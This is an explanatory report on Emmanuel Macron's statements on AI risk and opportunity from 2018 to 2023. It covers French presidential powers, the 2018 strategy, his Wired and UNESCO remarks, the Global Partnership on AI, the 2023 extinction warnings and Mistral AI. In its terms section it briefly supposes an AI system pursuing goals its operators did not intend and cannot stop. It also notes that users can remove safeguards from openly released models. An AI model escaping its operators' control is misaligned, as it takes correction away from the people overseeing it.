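# Emmanuel Macron's public statements on AI risk and opportunity, 2018 to 2025

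## What a French president can decide about AI, and how to read his statements

Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since May 2017. He presented a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, and in February 2025 he and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Over these years he has spoken repeatedly to researchers, investors, journalists and other heads of government about the dangers of AI, the innovation he hopes for, Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology, and the rules that should apply. A French president can act on some of these matters alone, but on others he needs the support of a prime minister, a parliament or the twenty-six other EU governments. How much weight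 a statement carries depends a good deal on whose support he needs to act on it.

### The president's powers

The French constitution splits executive power between a directly elected president and a prime minister who answers to Parliament. According to Constitute's English text, *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, the president appoints the prime minister, chairs the Council of Ministers, commands the armed forces and negotiates treaties. But Article 20 leaves it to the government to "determine and conduct the policy of the Nation", and the prime minister must countersign most of the president's formal acts.

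AI policy formally belongs to the government, but the president's influence over it depends on whether his camp holds the majority in the National Assembly, the lower house. When it does, he can deal with ministers directly and press a prime minister to resign, according to Vie publique's *Les relations du Gouvernement avec le président de la République* (2023), a page on the French state's public information site. Under "cohabitation", when an opposing majority forces its own prime minister on him, the president and prime minister keep much closer to their formal roles.

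*Les relations entre l'Élysée et Matignon* (Dulong, 2025), a study of the president's and prime minister's offices, describes how Macron at first made the decisions and the prime minister carried them out. Twelve advisers, all recruited by the president, worked for both offices. Dulong adds that the erosion of presidential majorities, and then the dissolution of the Assembly in 2024, upset this pattern. A promise Macron made in March 2018 therefore had a loyal majority behind it, but by February 2025 his prime minister was François Bayrou, whose government had no majority.

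The national AI strategy illustrates how the president and prime minister share the work. On 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the government published the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a plan to make France "an AI power", with a foreword by Bayrou. The plan comes from the prime minister's side, but the committee credits the president with starting and carrying the strategy since 2017, and it leaves some announcements for him to make at the summit. The strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, had €1.5 billion, mainly to build up research. The second has had €1 billion from France 2030, a state investment plan.

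Parliament passes the budget, so a president's spending pledge remains an announcement until a finance act contains the money. (A government can pass a finance act without a vote on the text, but only by risking its own fall.) Published totals also differ. The law firm Kramer Levin wrote in 2023 of €4 billion "dedicated to AI", whereas the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle counts a little over €2.5 billion invested since 2018. The largest figure in the record is the €109 billion for France that Macron told an audience at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February 2025 the summit would confirm. He described it as private investment, French and foreign, which a president can encourage but cannot compel (official transcript: Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*).

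The president has more freedom in diplomacy. He negotiates and ratifies treaties, although those that commit public funds or change statute law need an act of Parliament first. A summit declaration is not a treaty, so leaders can agree on one in a day and no court will enforce it.

The gap between what Macron says and what he can decide is widest on European law. According to the Council of the EU's *The Council's role in EU decision-making*, most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament then amend and adopt jointly. National ministers sit in the Council of the EU. Macron sits in the European Council, a different body where the heads of state or government meet. Under Article 15 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the European Council sets the Union's general political direction, normally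 by consensus, and has no legislative functions. It does influence particular laws, but unevenly. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The European Council* (2025) presents an analysis of laws under the ordinary procedure since 1999, which found that leaders' summit conclusions mention about 20% of them.

Even France's position in the Council of the EU is formally the prime minister's responsibility. Under *Décret no 2005-1283 du 17 octobre 2005* (2005), published in the Journal officiel, a secretariat under the prime minister's authority prepares French positions and sends instructions to the negotiators. A president with a cooperative government can decide that position in practice. But France has only one of the 27 votes, and when the Council decides by qualified majority, as it did on AI, it takes at least four states to block a text. So when Macron calls for looser European rules on AI, he is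 announcing a negotiating position.

### Risks and terms

*Catastrophic risk* from AI is the possibility that AI causes mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as electricity, food supply or health care. It could come from misuse, for instance if a group used AI to help design a pathogen, or from loss of control, if a system pursued goals its operators did not intend and they could not stop it. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive and could recover.

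Politicians mention other harms more often than catastrophic risk. An automated hiring tool may reject women or minorities at a higher rate (bias). People may use AI to spread large amounts of false text and video during an election campaign (disinformation). Employers may replace workers, companies may train models on personal data without consent, and a country may come to depend on foreign firms for systems that its hospitals and ministries need. These harms can be grave, and several are already happening. They differ from catastrophic risk in scale and in what a government can do afterwards. A court can compensate a rejected job applicant and a legislature can amend a bad privacy law, but little could be repaired after a catastrophe, so policy has to prevent it. The boundary is not sharp. A cyberattack on one hospital is an ordinary crime, but one that disabled a national health system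 for months might count as a catastrophe.

In the French constitution, *sovereignty* is the people's authority to govern themselves. Macron mostly uses the word to mean the industrial capacity of France and Europe to build and control key technology without depending on American or Chinese firms. His use of the word still allows for foreign partnerships. In his Grand Palais speech, he urged European companies to "buy European" but also promised new partnerships with American and Asian manufacturers to make more chips.

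A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses, such as customer-service assistants. EU law calls it a "general-purpose AI model".

The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the Parliament and Council adopted in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and techniques that manipulate vulnerable people. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, providers must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Some other uses carry lighter transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Most remaining uses, such as spam filters, carry no new obligations of this kind. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models,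 with extra duties for developers of the most capable ones, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. That chapter is where the Act comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, and France fought hardest over foundation models in the negotiations of late 2023.

### Questions to put to a statement

Macron has addressed very different audiences over the years, and four questions make the results comparable.

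- Which harms does he name?
- Who does he think should handle them: companies, researchers, the French state, the EU, or some international body?
- At what level should the rules be made?
- What does he say about speed?

The second and third can have different answers, since a national regulator may enforce a European rule, or a company may carry out tests to an international standard. The fourth needs care because "faster" can apply to several things. In the Grand Palais speech Macron pressed for acceleration throughout, and much of what he wanted to speed up was administrative, including permits, authorisations and the building of data centres. Someone who wants quicker permits could want the developers of the most powerful models either to slow down or to go as fast as possible, so his call for quicker permits does not show which he favours.

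When Macron leaves a risk out of a speech, he may think it negligible, but the audience may also have come to hear about something else, or nobody may have asked. An omission commits him to nothing, whereas if he denied a risk, for instance by claiming that no AI system could ever escape human control, one could ask for his grounds and compare the claim with what he said later. On 10 February 2025, he told investors and entrepreneurs that regulation and the protection of the public interest would come up the next day with the heads of state and government. His silence about catastrophe in that one speech is therefore weak evidence of his opinion. Silence across many years, including on occasions devoted to safety, would be stronger evidence of his priorities, but still not a denial.

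Readers can more easily miss a change in what a word refers to. In May 2024 Macron used "existential" about Europe's competitiveness, not human extinction. Anyone who found the word by searching his speeches, or read it in a headline, could think he had expressed a fear of extinction. Translation adds to the difficulty because the French *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, the name of the new *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, which Bayrou presents in his foreword to the February 2025 plan, could therefore suggest a body concerned with accidents or one concerned with attackers. The harm a speaker describes shows what he means more reliably than the word he uses for it.

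### The sources

Official French transcripts are the best evidence, but they have limits. French government offices often publish speeches with the warning *Seul le prononcé fait foi* (only the words as delivered count). For example, *Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre* (Philippe, 2018), the text of a technology summit speech by Macron's first prime minister, opens with this warning. Such a text may be the draft that aides wrote beforehand, and a speaker can depart from it.

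The Grand Palais transcript, by contrast, follows the speech as Macron gave it. It includes the point where he wonders how many French and English speakers are in the room and then switches language, so the English passages are his own words, not a translator's. It also contains slips. He appears to say that data centres need "tips" (he clearly meant chips), and the €109 billion becomes "9 billion" at one point. The transcript puts French electricity exports for the previous year at "90 TeraWatt", a unit of power, while the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle gives a net figure of 89 terawatt-hours, a quantity of energy. Numbers from a transcript are therefore worth checking against a second source.

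Interviews in English need no translation, but in them Macron is choosing words in a foreign language. The first important one appeared in the American magazine *Wired* in 2018. Liorel (2018), in *Bookmark : Interview d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'IA dans Wired*, a post on a French free-software forum, observed that Macron gave the whole interview in English and constantly said "I", presenting the strategy as his own. This is useful to a reader interested in his personal views, and an interviewer can also press him on points that a speechwriter would leave out.

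Press reports and commentary need the most caution because they usually quote a few translated sentences without their context. The March 2018 speech exists in several forms. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account in the Collège de France's newsletter, gives the date and the occasion, a day of debate around a report on AI by the member of parliament Cédric Villani. France Alumni, a site for former students in France, links to the Élysée's full transcript and video. Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* quotes a few lines in English, the first of which opens with a bracketed "[AI]" in place of Macron's own wording. Those lines are enough to show the theme of the speech, but not to establish that he left something out.

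Secondary accounts can also get simpler facts wrong. Kramer Levin attributes the proposal for the AI Act to the Parliament and the Council, but the Commission made it. The same note quotes, in fluent English, an answer Macron gave at the VivaTech fair in 2023, without indicating which language he used. The quotation may well be accurate, but readers should not rely heavily on its exact wording without a recording.

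### Main statements by date

VivaTech is an annual technology fair in Paris.

| Date | Place | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2018 | Collège de France, Paris | Researchers, companies and officials |
| 31 March 2018 (publication) | Interview with *Wired* | Readers of an American technology magazine |
| 12 November 2018 | UNESCO, Paris | Internet Governance Forum |
| 14 June 2023 | VivaTech, Paris | Technology founders, investors and press |
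| 11 December 2023 | Toulouse | Companies and researchers, at an event on France 2030 |
| 21 May 2024 | Élysée Palace, Paris | French AI researchers and founders |
| 9 February 2025 | Interview with France 2 | French television viewers |
| 10 February 2025 | Grand Palais, Paris | Investors, entrepreneurs and ministers at the AI Action Summit |
| 11 February 2025 | Grand Palais, Paris | Heads of state and government at the AI Action Summit |
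| 11 June 2025 | VivaTech, Paris | Technology founders, investors and press |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Governments and companies at the AI Impact Summit |

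## The "AI for Humanity" speech, the Wired interview and the search for global rules, 2018 to 2022

Macron launched the national strategy, under the English name "AI for Humanity", in a speech on 29 March 2018 that closed a day of talks at the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris. *Wired* published its interview with him two days later, and in November he spoke about AI again to an international audience at UNESCO. His reasoning hardly changed between these occasions. He thought France and Europe had to take part in building AI if their own views about privacy, fairness and democratic control were to count. At the Collège de France and at UNESCO he also called for a world panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

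### The Villani report

The strategy drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician who sat in the National Assembly for Macron's party. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had commissioned it, and work on it ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. The small team behind the report (Villani, Schoenauer et al., 2018) had members from Inria (France's national research institute for computer science), the state's advisory council on digital affairs and the defence procurement agency. Cassard reports that the team heard 450 people in France and abroad, and that 1,600 took part in a public consultation.

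Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology had already addressed some of these issues in December 2017, when it unanimously adopted a report whose title called for an AI that was "maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée" (controlled, useful and demystified), according to Observatoire de l'IA, Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Timeline des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'IA* (2022). The timeline also lists an earlier public plan to invest more than €25 million in each of ten French start-ups within five years.

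Villani's team put data at the centre of its economic advice. The American and Chinese giants had developed under very different models, and Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) argues that France and Europe would not necessarily find their place by producing a "European Google". They would need their own model, starting with a European system for sharing data, because most uses of AI depend on the available data.

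Villani summed up his report for the Collège de France audience in three words: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. According to Cassard, by sovereignty he meant protecting citizens through European data law and deciding which sectors to favour for the public good and which values to write into algorithms. He also wanted new bodies to exercise independent ethical control over the technology. Most of this is work for a legislature or a regulator, and a country could do nearly all of it without owning a large AI company. Villani's idea of sovereignty was therefore much less industrial than the one Macron later talked about.

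A week after the speech, Villani presented the report to members of both houses of Parliament. In the Assemblée nationale's record of the meeting, Roland Lescure, the chairman of its economic affairs committee, praised the Collège de France event for giving a very positive image of French modernity and responsibility. The government also appointed Bertrand Pailhès as national coordinator for the strategy, and parliamentarians later questioned him (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*).

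### Money and data

Macron gave the strategy four aims, which Cassard quotes at length. The first was to strengthen French research, above all by training and attracting people. The second was to open up data so that French "champions" could emerge. The third was to use French and European public money to speed up work in sectors from health to transport. The fourth was for France to help set the terms of the global political and ethical debate over AI.

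Nearly €400 million of the €1.5 billion in state money would go to calls for projects and to challenges aimed at breakthrough innovations. Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018) also lists €500 million in expected private funding.

Eight months later the government explained part of the spending in a press kit, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). A network of AI research institutes would share €100 million of state money, and partners were expected to bring the total to €300 million. The national research funding agency would get another €100 million for AI projects by 2022. France and the European Commission would put more than €170 million into computing, including a supercomputer near Paris with over a thousand specialised processors for training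 AI. The ministry also planned to create 40 research chairs and increase the number of funded doctoral students from 250 to 500 a year.

Two "grand challenges" had budgets of around €30 million each over three years. One was to improve medical diagnosis with AI, and the other was to make systems that use AI secure, certifiable and reliable. The second was the closest the 2018 strategy came to technical safety research, and its budget was about 2% of the headline €1.5 billion. Its goal was the kind of reliability required of any car or medical device that contains software, and the ministry did not connect it with any fear that an AI system might escape its operators' control.

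The goal in 2018 was to have AI work done in France, whoever paid for it, and the plan did not require independence from American companies. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche lists DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Samsung among the firms that opened or expanded AI laboratories in France that year, and cites them as proof of the quality of French talent. Facebook also gave $3 million towards researchers' computing power and $2 million for a challenge on sustainable development.

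Macron promised to publish data held by the state, and he also hoped to open a European debate on "access for general interest purposes to massive private databases", as quoted in PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018). Such access might allow public research to use a transport company's journey records or a search engine's logs. For health, he announced a "data hub", which the government launched that October to bring producers and users of medical data together, with plans to expand the national health database to cover clinical records. France would also allow tests of autonomous vehicles, and Digital Watch lists rules that would let companies experiment in several industries as one of the strategy's pillars.

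### The dangers in the speech

The strategy also included commitments to make algorithms more transparent and to guarantee their *loyauté*, a French legal term meaning roughly fair dealing towards the people a system affects. An algorithm that ranks job offers would fail this standard if it secretly favoured firms that paid for placement. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche lists both measures, along with training in digital ethics and a European discussion of algorithms. It acknowledges that AI "arouses fears" without specifying them, and its chapter on ethics gives no funding figures.

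When Macron talks about risk in the published extracts, he mostly means the risk of falling behind. He said France attracted employers because its researchers were excellent and cheaper than many others, but warned that this pool of talent would soon run dry (Campus France). He also insisted that the AI revolution was already happening, not fifty or sixty years away (Digital Watch). That is a reason to act quickly on the systems of 2018, such as diagnostic tools and driver assistance, but it gives little indication of what he expected from AI decades later.

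The day's programme, which Cassard reproduces, would have allowed a different conversation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned for years that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, appeared opposite the mathematician Stéphane Mallat in a session on the limits and possibilities of neural networks. Mallat said that AI needed demystifying and described it as a way of answering questions from data, such as which animal is in a picture. Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed global competition, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the French economy minister discussed how to produce AI champions. Cathy O'Neil, an American mathematician, dealt most directly with harm. Her subject was biased data, flawed algorithms and their effects on democracy.

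"Demystify" appears both in Mallat's remarks and in the title of the parliamentary report of December 2017, which suggests that influential people in French science and politics saw exaggerated ideas about AI as a problem in themselves. This may partly explain why a speech built on their advice focused on bias and opacity and did not address superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task). But Macron also chose his own emphasis and had heard from others that day.

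### The argument in *Wired*

Macron explained most fully why he wanted an AI strategy in his interview with *Wired*'s Nicholas Thompson. He was first impressed by AI's use in health care and self-driving cars, according to Science Trends' *French President Emmanuel Macron Charts Out France's Approach To Artificial Intelligence*. Health care was also his main example of the risks. Medical records could transform treatment, but private companies could also abuse them. For instance, an insurer that knew a patient's likely illnesses could refuse to cover him. Macron feared that misuse of AI could "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together", according to Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018).

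Macron also argued that different societies will strike different balances between privacy and convenience, and between individual freedom and technical progress. He called these collective preferences, and he thought Europe's differed from those of the United States and China. In America, he said, private companies were making choices that affected everyone's values, while in China the state was gathering data according to principles Europeans did not share. If Europe took no part in developing AI, it would receive systems that reflected other people's choices. He concluded that Europe had to be an active part of the AI revolution, and preferably one of its leaders, to have a say in the rules.

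Macron did not think abstaining from AI was possible. "Don't block the change because it's coming," he said, and advised being at the forefront to understand it better. He expected AI to destroy jobs in the very short run and create others in different sectors. He would consider the policy a success if France became first in Europe in AI for fields such as transport, defence, health and finance, and if a majority of the French understood and endorsed the change (Axios).

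His warning that AI could "jeopardize democracy" was mostly about decisions that people cannot examine. His example was university admissions. France was then moving applicants to a new national platform, Parcoursup, and an eighteen-year-old who failed to get a place might see only a black box. As head of state, he felt he had to guarantee that no such system discriminated by sex, age or another personal trait unless the public authorities had openly chosen that criterion. He said people would "eventually reject this innovation" if this issue did not receive as much attention as innovation from the start.

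For private companies, he relied more on pressure than on law. Mawad (2018), in *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says*, quotes his prediction that start-ups would win customers by explaining their algorithms and "the bias or non-bias" in them, and that larger rivals would then have to follow. This was optimistic, because customers can reward a clear explanation only if somebody can give one. Mallat had told the Collège de France that learning algorithms contain an enormous number of parameters, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. An engineer can publish all of them and still be unable to say why the system turned down a particular applicant. Admissions software that follows written rules is easier to open up, but even then the code alone does not fully explain a decision. After France published Parcoursup's code in the spring of 2018, applicants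 still could not see how individual universities had ranked them.

### Weapons and cars

Macron said he was "dead against" letting AI kill, "because I think you always need responsibility and assertion of responsibility" (Axios). Mawad paraphrased him as saying he would oppose turning lethal weapons into autonomous objects that needed no human intervention.

This objection was about accountability. When a soldier or commander orders a strike, a court or parliament can ask that person to answer for it, but nobody may be accountable for a target a machine selected by itself. Macron did not argue that such weapons might malfunction on a large scale or speed up a crisis between nuclear powers, which are the reasons most relevant to catastrophic risk. He also did not object to military AI in general, and defence was one of the fields in which he wanted France to lead. His position left hard cases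 unresolved. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire within seconds, and "human intervention" could mean that a person approves each shot or only that a person switched the system on beforehand.

His answer about self-driving cars came from the same principle. He called the idea of cars without drivers "pure imagination" and compared cars with airliners, where "you will need people to make the critical choice at critical moments". He mixed a preference with a forecast, and the forecast proved wrong in 2020, when the American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. If a government wants a person to make the critical choice, it has to require this, because the technology will not always make a person necessary.

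### American companies and the missing subject

Macron criticised the large American companies, although the French strategy had listed foreign laboratories in friendly terms. He said that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon did not pay all the taxes they should in Europe, and so contributed nothing towards the damage they caused, while the older industries they disrupted paid in full. He thought they might become too big to govern, and that the United States might one day choose to break them up (Axios). He also expected such companies to set up proper legal entities in Europe and follow its rules (Mawad).

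Neither Axios nor Mawad reports any remark by Macron about superintelligence or human extinction. Both were selecting the most newsworthy lines from a long conversation, and a fear that AI might end the human race would have been more newsworthy than a call for transparent algorithms, so Macron probably did not make that fear a theme. He may still have mentioned it in passing, and the two summaries do not show whether Thompson asked him about it.

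### Does building AI give a country a say over its rules?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a counterexample to the argument that Europe must lead in a technology in order to regulate it. When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Europe had no company to match Google or Facebook, yet both had to follow it. By November Macron himself was calling it a regulation "on the way to becoming a global standard" (Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). Europe's influence came from its market. The GDPR covers firms anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and fines can reach up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Few companies will give up hundreds of millions of prosperous customers to avoid the cost of complying. Macron's prediction that American firms would have to incorporate in Europe also depends on this market power,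 not on European leadership in technology.

A large market still does not provide expertise, an alternative supplier, or influence over what a company builds elsewhere and never sells in Europe. Officials who have never worked with people who train large models may write rules that address the wrong problems or that companies can easily get round. If French hospitals all relied on one American system, a regulator could threaten to ban it but would hesitate to do so.

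That last gap matters little for the harms Macron talked about. A recruitment tool in Texas that Europeans never use cannot discriminate against them. But if a laboratory abroad trained a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and the model leaked, the resulting epidemic would reach Europe even if the model had never been sold there. Market rules cannot prevent this, but a country with its own leading laboratory might at least be included in discussions about what nobody should build. Macron mainly applied his argument to privacy, where it is weakest, and left out catastrophic risk, where it is stronger.

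Even then, it is unclear how much leadership is enough. Axios presents Macron's investments as an attempt to bring France into a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China. In such a race, a country in fifth place would have no more say than one that never entered. Yet the official goals were only to keep France among the top five countries in AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche). Macron never said how leading Europe would give France influence over companies in California or ministries in Beijing. The most likely route is through the EU, whose rules a French government can help write, but that influence would again come from the power of the market.

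Racing also makes governments less willing to regulate. A developer whose safety tests take three months can run them and still be first if its nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is only two months behind, testing means losing the lead, and the firm's government will hear that a testing requirement hands the market to foreigners. Only a comfortable lead leaves room for caution, and Europe didn't have one because it was trying to catch up.

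Macron thought rules and speed supported each other because people would refuse technology they did not trust. The GDPR, he told the UNESCO audience, showed that "far from restricting innovation, regulation builds the user trust that businesses need so much". This was a reasonable argument for the harms he had in mind. Patients who fear that their records will end up with an insurer will not share them, which leaves medical AI without data to learn from. But the argument depends on users noticing the danger and being able to stop using the product. Nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether the model behind it would help a terrorist, and an attack would also harm people who never use it. The need for trust gives companies a commercial reason to limit bias and protect data, but much less of a reason to guard against rare disasters whose victims are mostly not their customers.

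In 2018 France could be strict with little risk to its own industry, because the firms it wanted to regulate were mostly American. Being strict became harder once France had a promising AI company of its own, as it did by the time of the AI Act negotiations in 2023.

### UNESCO, November 2018

Macron spoke at the Internet Governance Forum on 12 November 2018, the day after world leaders gathered in Paris to mark the centenary of the Armistice. The forum is an annual United Nations meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners, and it has no power to make rules. He told its members to change that, or at least to start producing concrete proposals as well as debate.

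Most of the speech was about the internet, including AI. Macron rejected two models of governing it. In the "Californian" model, strong private companies were in charge, and he said that they had great qualities but that nobody had elected them, adding "I don't want to hand over all my decisions to them". In the Chinese model, the state had found its place but had become "hegemonic". He said Europe should open a third path, in which governments would regulate together with companies and civil society (Macron). He had drawn the same contrast between private and state power in *Wired*, and here he applied it to the internet as a whole.

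His example of regulating together was a group of French regulators who would work with Facebook's experts in the first half of 2019 to develop proposals against hateful content. The arrangement would give officials inside knowledge, which is one of the better reasons for involving the industry, but it would also let Facebook help write the rules for itself. He warned businesses that disliked this approach that more regulation was coming anyway, and that they would be the first to suffer if governments designed it badly.

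He described deception more concretely than any other AI harm. He said he had been shown tools that used AI "to produce completely fake speeches", and he worried that people might soon be unable to detect doctored images and video. He proposed supporting trustworthy third parties, above all journalists, who could establish what was true. In content moderation, he said, AI could recognise a terrorist video but could not yet identify irony or parody, so judges and public authorities would have to settle the difficult cases.

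One passage comes close to discussing catastrophic risk, but it is about cyberattacks, not AI. Macron warned that the kind of attacks then occurring could disrupt strategic security services, health care and nearly all the hospitals of the countries represented. He feared that states would respond by retreating behind national networks, and that the internet would break apart. His main answer was the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration that more than 370 governments, companies and organisations had joined by the time he spoke. He did not suggest that AI might make such attacks easier or more frequent. The official transcript of the speech contains no mention of superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

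When he did turn to AI, he began by calling it "absurd" that Europe accounted for only 10% of world investment in the field, and he promised larger efforts by France, Germany and the EU. His proposal for an international panel followed directly. For Macron, investing faster and asking scientists to examine what the investment might lead to were two parts of one policy.

### From a climate panel for AI to a partnership

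He had first made the proposal at the Collège de France, where he called for a "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle" (Cassard). GIEC is the French name for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists assess published climate research. They do little new research for the panel and do not prescribe policy. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Macron wanted a source of independent world expertise that could measure scientific progress in AI and organise democratic debate about it.

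By November, Macron was saying that the panel should bring in civil society and innovators as well as leading scientists, with support from UNESCO on ethics and from the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, on innovation. It would consider the ethical, technical and scientific sides of AI together. He and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had committed to it, and France would take it forward when it chaired the G7 in 2019. Macron promised to bring AI specialists together around the middle of that year to lay the foundations, and to take stock in the autumn (Macron). Sixteen days after these remarks, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche described the proposal as "an international study group on AI", a much less demanding project than an IPCC.

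The IPCC would have been difficult to copy for AI. Climate scientists mostly publish their data, while a growing share of important AI research was taking place inside companies that could choose what to disclose. The IPCC also needs six or seven years for a full round of reports. An AI panel starting on that schedule in 2018 would have begun before OpenAI released GPT-2 and delivered its first findings after GPT-4. And the IPCC studies a fairly definite question, the causes and effects of warming, whereas "the ethical, technical and scientific dimensions" of AI cover almost everything from biased hiring software to the future of human control. A panel with so broad a mandate could have studied catastrophic risk, but Macron's description did not require it to.

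France and Canada announced an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence" in December 2018. American officials resisted it during the French G7 presidency, arguing that it might burden companies with regulation. The specialists met in Paris at the end of October 2019, later than Macron had promised, at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, which was named after his strategy. The project began work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. Its fifteen founding members included France, Canada, India, the EU and, after a change of mind, the United States, but not China. Macron's own role is clearest at the start, when he proposed the panel, reached the agreement with Trudeau and committed France's G7 presidency to it. The partnership that emerged was a compromise among many governments.

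The partnership differed from his proposal in more than name. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Paris and Montreal supported four expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. These groups ran projects and wrote reports, but they did not produce the kind of regular, government-approved assessment of the whole field that gives the IPCC its authority. None of the four was devoted to catastrophic risk. The partnership's members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI in 2024. By then, a panel closer to the one Macron had described was working on an international scientific report about the safety of advanced AI, but that report was commissioned at the British summit at Bletchley Park.

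## Extinction warnings, VivaTech and Bletchley Park, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next seven months, the idea that AI might cause human extinction spread from specialists to mainstream politics, and three researchers founded the kind of French AI company Macron had wanted since 2018. At the VivaTech fair in June 2023, he talked at length about helping such companies, but press reports from the time don't quote him on extinction.

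### The warnings of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, who had taken part in the Collège de France talks on the day Macron launched his strategy.

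On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a second appeal, a single sentence calling on governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of them, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had also spoken at the Collège de France in 2018.

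Someone could put the chance of extinction at a few per cent and still sign the May statement, because even a small chance can be reason enough to want governments to work on the risk, as they do with nuclear war.

Macron met Altman in Paris on 23 May. According to a photo caption in Outlook India's *French President Emmanuel Macron Wants To Boost AI* (2023), they discussed several AI topics, but the caption does not list them. Altman had told American senators a week earlier that the government should license the most capable models, and he signed the extinction statement a week after the meeting. Macron therefore had a chance to hear the warning about extinction from someone building the technology, but there is no public sign that Altman raised it with him.

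Macron hosted a meeting on AI at the Élysée on 8 June. Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France’s AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023), citing anonymous sources, reports that the guests discussed France's place in the AI race, the technology's good and bad effects on society, and the AI Act. Macron mostly listened. One guest was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but publicly dismissed their fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the other guests Bloomberg names worked for companies, including Google, the defence start-up Helsing and the new French firm Mistral AI. They were a good group to ask about French industry, but would have given Macron a less complete picture of the scientific disagreement over extinction, if the subject came up at all.

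### The founding of Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had been a researcher at Google DeepMind. His co-founders, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, had both worked on LLaMA at Meta, a family of language models that many outside developers had built on. The company was four weeks old when it announced it had raised €105 million at a valuation of €240 million, according to *AI at the Paris doorstep* (Przemek, 2023).

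Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, led the investment. *Government Gone Wild* (O'Brien, 2023) lists among the other investors Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. O'Brien also found that Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was a founding shareholder. Mistral had French founders and was based in France, but much of its money came from abroad. That fits Macron's idea of sovereignty, which leaves room for foreign partners.

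By June 2023 Mistral was a candidate for the French AI "champion" that had been only a hope in 2018, and the state had a financial interest in its success. Mistral planned to release its models openly, so that others could download and adapt them. This suited Macron's aims because a French hospital or ministry could run a model on its own computers without relying on an American supplier. Open release is harder to reconcile with concern about catastrophic risk, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards. A company that offers a model only through its own website can still correct or withdraw it.

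### Mensch's question at VivaTech

Macron appeared on stage at VivaTech on 14 June with four entrepreneurs, who could each ask him one question. Mensch went first, asking how France and Europe would help European champions emerge. He argued that they could not depend too heavily on partners for such an important technology. He accepted that AI needed regulation, but he saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation" in the European Parliament's current discussions, and asked how to steer those discussions in the right direction (The French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023)).

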